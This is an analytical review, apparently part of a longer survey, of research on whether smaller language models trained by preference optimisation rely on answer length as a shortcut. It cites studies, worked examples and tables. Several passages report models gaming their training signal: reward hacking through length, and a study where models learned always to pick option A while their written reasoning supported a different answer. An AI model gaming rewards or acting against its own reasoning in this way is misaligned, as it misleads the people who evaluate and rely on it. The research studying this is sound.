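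Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking of losses on HH, using a rank-8 adapter to limit capacity and a required margin of 1. After 550 steps, accuracy averaged over five runs was 71.6 percent for DPO, 94.5 percent for a squared loss and 99.7 percent for the cubic hinge. Zhao and colleagues' similarly sized Qwen reward model ordered only roughly 71 percent of HH test pairs correctly, so the 99.7 percent was probably measured on pairs the model had trained on, including any with doubtful labels.

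If so, the experiment is evidence against capacity as the obstacle. All three losses used an adapter of the same rank, and with the cubic hinge that adapter could order nearly every pair. DPO's lower score must then come from its smaller gradients on pairs that miss the margin. Mohri and Zhong also report that DPO reached a target margin on only 58.0 percent of test pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute such shortfalls partly to LoRA, but they didn't compare LoRA with full training.

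Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, attribute a similar shortfall in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to its limited capacity. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model's log-ratios rarely passed the chosen margin, even late in training. But when they raised $\beta$ to 1 or more, so many pairs passed it within a few iterations that training stalled. The model could evidently reach the margin when that required a smaller change in its outputs. They did not train a larger model for comparison.

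### From the theorems to small models

Gopalan and colleagues prove that a restricted model can learn the wrong order, but their theorem is not about length. In the one-parameter example, $\theta$ represents length only by interpretation. If it had tracked quality instead, DPO would have found the right order. To apply the theorem to small language models, one would have to show that the rewards they can express lie closer to length than to correctness or tone, and that common preference datasets contain the mix of comparisons that pulls the projection towards length.

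It is also unproved that recognising quality, relative to length, takes more of the budget in small models than in large ones. The budget example doesn't strictly need this, because if both features took twice as much of the budget in a small model, it could rely on length where a large one relied on quality. But if a small model can recognise quality almost as easily as length, as it might for simple questions, reducing its capacity would not make it rely on length. Nobody has measured how much of the budget each feature takes at different model sizes. Park and colleagues tested only one size and said it was unclear how length exploitation depends on model size.

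The theorems also describe the lowest loss a model can reach. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the model near its reference, but real runs often use a $\beta$ of about 0.1 and stop after one or a few passes through the data. A small model that still prefers length when training stops may have too little capacity, or it may need more steps. Training until the loss stops falling, while varying size, adapter rank and $\beta$ one at a time, could distinguish these explanations.

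## Length reliance measured across model sizes

Several studies compare how much models of different sizes rely on length. They need tests specific to length, because a model's overall accuracy is little evidence of which features it uses.

### Tests that separate length from other preferences

Suppose, as in the two-feature example, that the longer answer is the chosen one in 68 percent of pairs. Here are three invented reward models that all order 68 percent of those pairs correctly:

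| What the model uses | Correct when the longer answer was chosen | Correct when the shorter answer was chosen | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Length and quality | 80% | 42.5% | 68% |
| Quality only | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The length-only model misjudges every pair in which the shorter answer is better, yet it has the same overall score as the model that ignores length.

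The quickest check is to compare a model's accuracy with the length-only accuracy on the same data. If the model does better, it must be using something besides the rule "the longer answer wins", although that could still be a more refined rule about length. If it does no better, we can't tell whether it relies on length, because the quality-only model in the table wouldn't beat the baseline either. The baseline varies widely between datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the chosen answer was longer in 55 percent of pairs in one preference set for a 1-billion-parameter model, and in 82 percent of pairs for which a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. An accuracy of 80 percent would be 25 points above the baseline on the first set but 2 points below it on the second.

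Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their three datasets. Its implicit reward ordered 57 percent of pairs correctly on WebGPT, 62 percent on Stack and 78 percent on RLCD. These scores are about 1, 2 and 15 points above the length-only accuracy so, judging by overall accuracy alone, DPO may have learned little besides length on WebGPT and Stack.

It is more informative to split the pairs by which answer is longer. Zhao and colleagues did this for their two reward models, which were 24 and 33 points more accurate on pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. Such a gap shows that length affects the reward, but its size also depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose a small model and a large one both add 0.5 to the reward of the longer answer. Their other features favour the chosen answer by an average of 0.3 in the small model and 1.5 in the large one, with a standard deviation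 of 1 in both. The small model then orders 79 percent of pairs correctly when the longer answer was chosen and 42 percent when the shorter one was. The large model's figures are 98 and 84 percent. The small model relies on length more, even though both models have the same preference for it, because its other features favour the chosen answer less strongly.

Another test uses pairs of nearly equal length, on which a model that judges only by length could do no better than guess. Few pairs in a dataset may qualify, and those few may be unusual, so some researchers make their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers took a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), and had a language model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward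 model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or expanded.

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the margin of every training pair from the second epoch on. Most margins stayed close to zero. In the great majority of pairs that the models got badly wrong, they followed the length rule and gave the higher reward to the longer, rejected answer.

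For models that write answers, the usual measure is the length-controlled win rate. A regression predicts the judge's choices partly from answer lengths, and removing its length term gives the adjusted win rate. This corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, but it doesn't show how far the trained model's own reward depends on length, since a model can improve its answers and lengthen them at the same time.

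### Three sizes of Pythia

The main evidence for the claim about small models comes from the 2024 work on overoptimisation by Rafailov and colleagues. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each model first learned to imitate summaries and then went through the preference pairs once. The researchers repeated this with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, which treat the margin $m$ differently:

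| Loss | Formula | What it does as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Keeps pushing, more and more weakly |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $(m-1)^2$ | Pulls the margin back once it exceeds 1 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Stops pushing at a margin of 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With the larger KL budgets, the models did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst under all three losses and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined only slightly or not at all.

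A falling win rate doesn't show that length was to blame, so Rafailov and colleagues fitted a line to the relation between length and reward:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})} = \hat\gamma\,|y^{(i)}| + \epsilon^{(i)}.$$

The left side is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, which would only rescale it. Each $y^{(i)}$ is an answer that the trained model wrote to a new prompt $x^{(i)}$, $|y^{(i)}|$ is its length, $\hat\gamma$ is the slope of the line, and $\epsilon^{(i)}$ is the part of the left side that the line doesn't explain. Each model size and checkpoint (a saved version of a model) has its own fitted line. The $R^2$ of each line measures length reliance directly, because it is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains.

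$R^2$ was higher for weaker models, with the clearest difference between the 1-billion-parameter model and the two larger ones. It was also higher at smaller KL budgets for every model size. The researchers based their hypothesis about limited capacity on these two patterns. They published the values in a plot without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its strength.

The evidence is narrow for such a general hypothesis, because it comes from one family of models and one summarisation dataset. Most of the difference is between the smallest model and the other two, so it could reflect something particular to Pythia 1B.

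The result for KL budgets is also ambiguous, since a model can be close to its reference either because $\beta$ is large or because training has only just begun. If some of the regressions used checkpoints from partway through training, a high $R^2$ at a small KL divergence might mean only that models learn length first.

### Share of the reward and total effect

At a larger KL budget, answers can grow longer even as length explains less of the reward. The invented figures below illustrate this with the standard deviation in an answer's log-ratio due to length and that due to everything else. They assume the two sources are independent, so the squares of the standard deviations add up to the total variance.

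| KL budget | From length | From everything else | Length's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| Large | 6 | 12 | 20% |

With the larger budget, the effect of length triples, which would make answers longer. But the effect of everything else grows twelvefold, so length's share falls from 80 to 20 percent.

In the end-of-answer illustration, an extreme case, the log-ratio was a linear function of length, so length explained all of it. Length would still explain all of it if training had lowered the ending probability only from 0.01 to 0.0099, which would lengthen the average answer by about one token. A high $R^2$ and verbose answers can therefore each occur without the other.

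### What a sum over tokens does to the regression

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it tends to rise with length in a model's own answers even if the model hasn't learned to prefer length. How much this affects $R^2$ depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model.

Let each token add an amount with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ to the log-ratio. In a model's own answers, $\mu$ is the KL divergence per token. Let the answers have mean length $N$ and variance in length $V$, and suppose that length and the amounts per token are independent. Then

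$$R^2 = \frac{\mu^2 V}{N s^2 + \mu^2 V}.$$

Take again the model that learned only to use British spelling. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every token is a word with two spellings and that the reference model uses both equally often. The answers average 40 tokens, with a standard deviation of 15, before and after training.

| Probability of the British spelling after training | KL divergence per answer | $R^2$ of an ordinary line | $R^2$ of a line through zero |
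|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 5% | 32% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 20% | 67% |
| 80% | 7.7 | 40% | 85% |
| 90% | 14.7 | 64% | 93% |

None of these models prefers long answers, but length explains up to 64 percent of the reward. The last column matters because Rafailov and colleagues fitted a line with no constant term, so it passes through zero. The usual $R^2$ for such a line is larger because it measures variation from zero instead of from the mean.

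This weakens the result for model size, because the 1-billion-parameter model's much higher KL values could by themselves have raised its $R^2$. The comparison would avoid this problem only if the models had moved equally far from their references, which using the same $\beta$ does not guarantee. Their answer lengths would also need a similar spread, because in the 70 percent row, doubling the standard deviation of length from 15 to 30 tokens raises the ordinary $R^2$ from 20 to 50 percent.

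Summing over tokens casts less doubt on the result for KL budgets. It makes $R^2$ rise with the KL divergence, but Rafailov and colleagues found a higher $R^2$ at smaller budgets. Summing therefore can't explain that pattern and may have hidden part of it.

Scoring answers that the reference model wrote as well could separate the two explanations. In the 80 percent row, each token adds an average of 0.19 to the log-ratio for the trained model's own answers but subtracts an average of 0.22 for the reference model's answers. So without a length preference, longer answers get higher rewards in the first set and lower rewards in the second. The model with the lower ending probability gives longer answers higher rewards in both sets. A positive slope on the reference model's answers would therefore be much stronger evidence of a learned preference than a positive slope on the trained model's own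 answers.

Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on answers from the dataset. The trained model didn't write those answers, so summing the reward over tokens may lower it as answers get longer. A real preference for length could offset this effect and leave a correlation near zero.

### The length sensitivity coefficient

Liu, Bai and colleagues, whose argument about DPO's gradient appeared earlier, proposed a different measure. When one answer in a pair is longer, their method, LD-DPO, multiplies the log-probability of each token beyond the shorter answer's length by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the method is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ it ignores the extra tokens.

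They tried values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 and defined the length sensitivity coefficient as

$$\gamma = 1 - \alpha_s,$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the value that gave the best results. A model that does best when training discounts most of the extra text thus has a high coefficient. Liu, Bai and colleagues state the coefficients for the two Llama models, and the one for Qwen2 follows from its best $\alpha$ of 0.6. In the table, MT-Bench is the set of 80 questions mentioned earlier, which a language model scores out of 10, and the win rates are length-controlled.

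| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench before DPO | Win rate before and after DPO | Coefficient $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 13 billion | 6.35 | 23.5% → 25.5% | 0.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 7.36 | 38.3% → 40.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 7.95 | 34.1% → 35.6% | 0.4 |

Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length. In this comparison, the largest model is both the weakest and the most sensitive, the opposite of what we would expect if small models relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues referred to both weaker and smaller models, but only "weaker" fits both sets of results.

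The three models also differ in their training data and architecture, so a comparison within each family is more useful. Liu, Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base versions, which have the same number of parameters but had only brief imitation training before DPO. These versions scored between 5.5 and 6.3 on MT-Bench, and their best $\alpha$ was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower, which makes the coefficient that much higher. At the same size, then, the weaker version of each model is more sensitive to length.

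The coefficient is only an indirect measure of length reliance, however, because it is the training setting that led to the best answers rather than the share of the reward that length explains. That setting also depends on how much useful content the extra text contains. Llama3-8B-Instruct did worse with $\alpha = 0$ than with 0.5, which Liu, Bai and colleagues take as a sign that longer answers carry preferences worth learning. A model that can learn more from this text might do best with a larger $\alpha$ than another model, even if both were equally inclined to favour length.

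A second measurement in the same work shows a much smaller difference between the two Llama models. Liu, Bai and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, first for whole answers and then without the longer answer's extra tokens. When the chosen answer was longer, leaving out the extra tokens raised the result by 19.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat and 18.4 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. When the rejected answer was longer, it lowered the result by 14.0 and 13.7. These changes were only 7 and 2 percent greater for the larger model. Even that may have little to do with preference, because the calculation doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities. A model that predicts text less well gives every extra token a lower probability, whatever it has learned about length.

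### Comparisons in which size mattered less

Singhal and colleagues considered whether their 7-billion-parameter reward models relied on length because they were too small. They trained new reward models from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but accuracy improved only marginally. They concluded that size was not the main obstacle to learning from their datasets.

But they checked accuracy, not length reliance, and accuracy can stay the same while reliance changes. In the table of three invented models at the start of this section, accuracy is 68 percent whether the model uses length alone or ignores it. The larger models also came from a newer generation, so size was not the only difference. Almost doubling the number of parameters didn't help much with these labels, but that doesn't conflict with the regression results from Pythia.

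In the same experiments, changing the training data while model size stayed the same was enough to change how strongly reward models favoured longer answers, and even to reverse the preference. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each group. For reward models with 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. For a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness, it was about −0.3, perhaps because a brief refusal is often the safest answer.

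Research on automatic translation has tested the capacity explanation more directly. If small models can't separate length from quality, the bias should shrink as models grow. *Penalizing Length* (2025) examines MetricX-24, a set of translation-scoring models in three sizes, all trained on the same data. For translations out of English, the smallest model preferred the shorter translation 51.6 percent of the time, the middle one 53.8 percent and the largest 54.7 percent. These averages are close to 50 percent partly because biases in different languages cancel out, so they are a weak guide to the bias in any one language. Increasing model size changed which languages the bias affected and in which direction, but did not reliably reduce it. The paper therefore attributes the bias to the training data. Because the models were trained to score translations rather than write preferred answers,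 the result is more relevant to the capacity explanation in general than to DPO.

Answer position can be tested more cleanly than length as a shortcut, because researchers can make it perfectly predictive in training and useless in the test. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and made option A correct every time. They trained ten models from three families by reinforcement learning, using low-rank adapters. A model could earn full reward by solving each problem or by always choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions, and compared them with models trained on shuffled options.

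After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about what guessing would give. With shuffled training it got 67 percent right. Size seemed to protect the Qwen2.5 models against the shortcut, since the larger ones, with up to 14 billion parameters, kept most of their accuracy. But Llama 3.1-8B did almost as badly as the small Qwen model, choosing A 94 percent of the time and getting 31 percent right instead of 82. Mishra and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't determine how susceptible a model is.

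They also asked how often a model chose the wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the correct solution. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another. Option D was 2, but the model chose A. The table gives the share of such cases on the test questions, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini:

| Model | After training with shuffled options | After training with A always correct |
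|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 31% | 27% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4% | 9% |

A stricter check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning gave lower figures, such as 19 percent instead of 66 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. By both measures, some models could still solve the problems after their choices had come to follow the shortcut. Likewise, a small model that always prefers the longer answer might still be able to recognise a better one.

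The share peaks at 3 billion parameters among the Qwen models and rises with size among the Llama models, so neither family shows a steady decline. Very small models may have low shares because they seldom reason correctly in the first place. An important difference from preference training on length is that option A was right in every training example, whereas length predicts the label much less reliably in most preference data.

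### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the regression by Rafailov and colleagues on models released in 2025 or 2026. The Tülu 2 models that Hu and colleagues compared are also from an older family. The larger models kept more of their gain from DPO when answer lengths were similar. This fits the claim that smaller models depend more on length, but the comparison measures win rates, not the learned reward.

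The closest comparison of newer models is Fein and colleagues' test with mathematics solutions. They examined five reward models, including two built on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, that were trained through the same pipeline. All five showed a statistically significant length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa barely did better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length, but often preferred the correct solution when it was longer. Several of the newer models did the opposite and penalised correct solutions for being long.

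Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. They also say that the bias varies in strength and direction with the architecture. The newer models are poor evidence for or against the original claim because their developers had already tried to reduce the length bias. A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same ordinary preference data.

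In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed vision-language models photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food, and asked them to choose the correct description from four. In one version of each question, the correct description was short and the other three were long. In another, the correct description was long and the others were short. Larger open models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate when all the descriptions were equally long. But they still lost a lot of accuracy when the correct one was shorter than the others, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't remove the bias.

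Their results for bird photographs show what does change it. In some versions the descriptions named the species, which makes the task easier for a model that recognises the bird:

| Model | Species named | Accuracy, correct option shorter | Accuracy, correct option longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 45.2% | 92.8% | 47.7 points |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 80.3% | 95.8% | 15.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 54.5% | 80.0% | 25.5 points |
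| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 72.7% | 85.2% | 12.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 50.7% | 93.9% | 43.2 points |

When species names were given, the two proprietary models relied on length far less than the 7-billion-parameter model did. Without the names, GPT-4o's gap was larger than the small model's had been with them. Blurring the images also strengthened the bias. The same model thus relied on length more when the evidence it was supposed to use was harder to extract, as would be expected if length reliance depends on how available the other features are to the model. That availability may change with the task as much as with the model's size.

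These models were answering questions, though, not learning from preference pairs. The longer descriptions also contained more visual details, so a model that chose them may have been responding partly to those details.

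## Training runs in which the shortcut took over

In two 2026 studies of preference training, models seem to have learned a superficial feature instead of what they were meant to learn from the labels. In one, a very small model learned to write far too little. In the other, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters learned to rank the responses in their training pairs well but hardly improved on benchmarks. Both results could support the claim that small models rely most on length as a shortcut, but the data also fit other explanations.

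### A model that learned to stop early

Qian wanted to make a model's Chinese essays sound less mechanical. The model, Qwen3-0.6B with further training on 50 million tokens of text, wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts that asked for about 300 characters. Qian paired essays on the same prompt whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters, which gave 382 pairs. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each pair twice with the order swapped. It made the same choice both times for 307 pairs, and in 68 percent of those it chose the shorter essay.

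Qian kept the 67 agreed pairs from eight prompts for testing and used the other 240 for DPO, with a rank-32 adapter and $\beta = 0.1$. Each training step used one pair.

| Run | Pairs | Steps | Passes through the pairs | Median length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 237 characters |
| First | 89 | 300 | 3.4 | 151 |
| Second | 240 | 480 | 2.0 | 75 |
| Third, lengths within 30 characters | 90 | 270 | 3.0 | 121 |

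These lengths come from the paper's table. Its text gives different figures for some runs, and the paper doesn't explain the differences. For the third run, the text gives 170 characters and the table gives 121. For two later runs, in which Qian added a term to the loss to restore length, the text gives 246 and 213 characters and the table gives 173 and 156. By either figure, the third run shortened the essays even though the two essays in each pair were similar in length.

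The first run also improved the style. A measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, a score for resemblance to speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge barely changed. In 24 comparisons on the held-out prompts, the judge preferred the trained model's essays to the original's 83 percent of the time. The same judge had favoured shorter essays in the training data, so brevity may have helped. But the model had learned more than to write shorter essays. It still won about 77 percent of the 16 comparisons in which the lengths differed by at most 100 characters. And although shorter essays have less room for repetition, brevity doesn't so easily explain the higher speech score.

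We don't know whether this was still true after the second run. Qian rejected that model because its essays were too short, and left it out of the blind comparison. The paper gives no style scores for it either, so we can't conclude from the fall to 75 characters that length was the only thing the model had learned.

### Explanations for the short essays

The judge's choices could have produced this result in a model of any size. In the two-feature example, length also predicted 68 percent of the labels, and its weight settled at 0.75 with no limit on the model's capacity. If brevity predicted the judge's choices independently of other qualities, a large model that fitted Qian's labels well would have learned to favour brevity too.

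A preference of that strength can make a model's output much shorter. Suppose, as in the end-of-answer illustration, that a model can change only its probability of stopping, that each token is one character, that the essays in a pair differ by 50 characters, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. To give the shorter essay a margin of 0.75, the model would have to cut its average length from 237 characters to about 7. Qian's training shortened output far less than that, but in the second run the median length still fell by 162 characters, more than the largest difference Qian allowed within a pair.

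In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues saw a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, overshoot its data in a similar way. The model originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1. Reversing the labels lowered the original average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. Training the model only to imitate the three-heading answers lowered it slightly, to 4.4. The overshoot therefore came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

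Geng and colleagues also found that a judge's labels can change the length of a larger model's answers. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In one run they always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred, and in another GPT-4o chose. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5 percent of pairs, but the model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues attribute this to language-model judges' preference for long answers, the opposite of what Qian observed.

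The judge's choices, which Qian calls a length preference, may partly reflect a reasonable dislike of repetition. The judge cited repetition more often than any other flaw, and the pairs could include one badly degenerate essay. Essays that get stuck in a loop are often long, so rejecting them would tend to favour shorter ones. In that case, the small model's weakness helped create the correlation between brevity and preference. A stronger model that rarely looped would have produced pairs with less of this correlation, so model size could affect reliance on the shortcut through the data, even if it didn't affect how a model learns from given pairs.

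The small number of pairs may also have contributed. If the training pairs resembled the full set, the judge preferred the longer essay in only about 77 of the 240, so the model had few examples from which to learn when a longer essay is better. But small datasets don't always cause this failure. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with as few as 1,000 pairs, though that is about four times as many as Qian used, and they had selected pairs with large differences in quality.

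The second run had 60 percent more steps than the first, which could account for much of its extra shortening. Repeated passes don't explain why it was worse, because it went through its pairs fewer times. Changing the number of pairs while keeping the number of steps fixed would have separated their effects.

The third run is the most puzzling because its pairs were matched for length. Qian's explanation is that colloquial writing tends to be brief, so a model that learns the style also writes less. Another possibility is that matching made the length differences smaller but left them correlated with the label. Qian mentions that the judge still picked the shorter side 62 percent of the time when the two sides were within 30 characters of each other, but it's unclear from the paper whether these picks were training labels or later evaluations.

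If the matched pairs were used as training labels, they still rewarded brevity. In the end-of-answer illustration, fitting a 62 percent preference for the shorter essay when the two differ by 15 characters requires about twice as large a change per character as fitting a 68 percent preference when they differ by 50. But the smaller gap makes the initial push toward brevity weaker, so a short run may shorten the output less. To remove the incentive, the essays in each pair would have to be exactly equal in length, or the shorter one would have to win half the time at every size of gap.

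Capacity may still have an effect, but the experiment can't measure it because Qian trained no larger model on the same pairs. Qian also worked alone and used only one judge and one kind of essay. The closest comparison is Hong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on pairs in which the shorter answer was always chosen. Its output on competition problems fell by 38 percent, while Qian's model cut its output by about two thirds after training on a weaker signal. This is consistent with small models being more vulnerable, but the difference in task could also explain it, because a mathematical solution stops working if too much text is removed, whereas an essay can be any length.

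### When the larger model always supplies the chosen answer

The second study criticises preference data that was labelled without a judge. Geng and colleagues had proposed a cheap way to make preference pairs, in which two models from the same family answer each prompt and the larger model's answer is always labelled as chosen. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is very good. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues point out that anything the larger model does more often than the smaller one also predicts the label, whether or not it makes the answer better.

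Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have it and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. A simple rule picks the answer with the feature and guesses when both or neither have it. If the feature is more common in rejected answers, the rule picks the answer without it. Its accuracy, which is the feature's predictivity, is

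$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \frac12 + \frac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

Suppose 90 percent of the larger model's answers and 30 percent of the smaller model's have lists, independently of each other. The chosen answer is the only one with a list in $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63$ percent of pairs, and the rejected answer is the only one with a list in $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3$ percent. Picking the answer with a list, and guessing on the remaining 34 percent of pairs, is therefore right $63 + 17 = 80$ percent of the time. The formula gives the same result, $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80$.

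Adding prompts doesn't shrink the gap between the two models' habits, so the accuracy stays at 80 percent. An overall average can also hide the gap. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 90 percent of its answers on mathematics and 30 percent on programming, and the smaller model does the reverse. A model that can tell the subjects apart can use lists to order 80 percent of the pairs in each correctly, even though the rule's overall accuracy is 50 percent when the two subjects are equally common.

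Curci and colleagues assume that the two answers are independent, but their formula holds without that assumption. It also applies to pairs labelled by a judge, with $p_c$ and $p_r$ as the shares of all chosen and all rejected answers that have the feature. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that pairs from two fixed models are worse than judged pairs. The argument for that comes from their second proposition, which says that if many models write the answers, the accuracy depends on the average gap between the models, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. They cancel completely only if answers are selected without regard to the feature and the feature is unrelated to quality. If better models write longer answers, some of the length signal remains however many models are used.

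### Length gaps and benchmark results

Curci and colleagues tested the idea by modifying the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an openly released 1-billion-parameter model. In the original data, many models had written the answers and a language model had ranked them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of five fixed pairs of models. They then trained other models on each resulting dataset for 1,000 steps of 128 answer pairs.

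The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer, the median difference in length, in characters, and the change in average benchmark score after training, in percentage points. The "four models" are Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B. They were tested on seven benchmarks, and OLMo 2 1B was tested on four.

| Source of the answers | Chosen answer longer | Median difference | Score change, four models | Score change, OLMo 2 1B |
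|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 86.96% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 47.72% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 43.84% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

Length was a strong shortcut in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap, but training on them still gave much worse results than training on the original data. When the model being trained was OLMo 2 1B, the results were even worse than with the Qwen3 pairs. Length therefore can't be the main reason the OLMo 2 pairs did badly, and Curci and colleagues suspect differences in formatting.

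Their loss also divides each answer's implicit reward by its number of tokens, which should reduce the influence of length. They didn't report the length of the trained models' answers, so we can't tell whether training on the Qwen3 or Gemma pairs made the models wordier.

On average, the share of training pairs that the models ordered correctly was about 27 percent higher with the fixed pairs than with the original data, but benchmark scores rose less or fell. Curci and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shortcut and call it reward hacking. They argue that the intended preference was equally strong in both cases, so the extra accuracy must have come from something else.

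However, the answers were different, so the differences in quality may have been too. A model with 4 billion parameters may write better answers than one with 0.6 billion so consistently that labels based on model size are more reliable than a judge's choices among many models. High training accuracy would then be a sign of clean labels. The weak benchmark results make this less likely, but benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what a model learned from its labels. For example, Lee and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of pairs, including some that preferred a wrong solution to a correct one. All four raised its average score in mathematics, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0.

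### Results for larger models

If limited capacity caused the failures, larger models should have suffered less. Curci and colleagues trained seven models on both the original data and answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B:

| Trained model | Original data | Qwen3 pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | +0.46 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | 2.2 |
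| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | 3.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | 1.2 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | 1.0 |

The three smallest models all improved a little on the Qwen3 pair, while three of the four largest got worse. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped the most and also did worse than the 4-billion model from the same family. But the smallest model fell furthest short of its result on the original data, and the largest came closest to matching its own. These figures don't support a simple relationship with size in either direction, and none measures how much a model relies on length.

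The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Higher rates often caused large losses on the fixed pairs, so Curci and colleagues later tried lower ones, but not in the first experiments, which included Qwen1.5-7B. Some of that model's drop may therefore be due to the training settings. At lower rates, a gain close to zero may only mean that the model changed very little.

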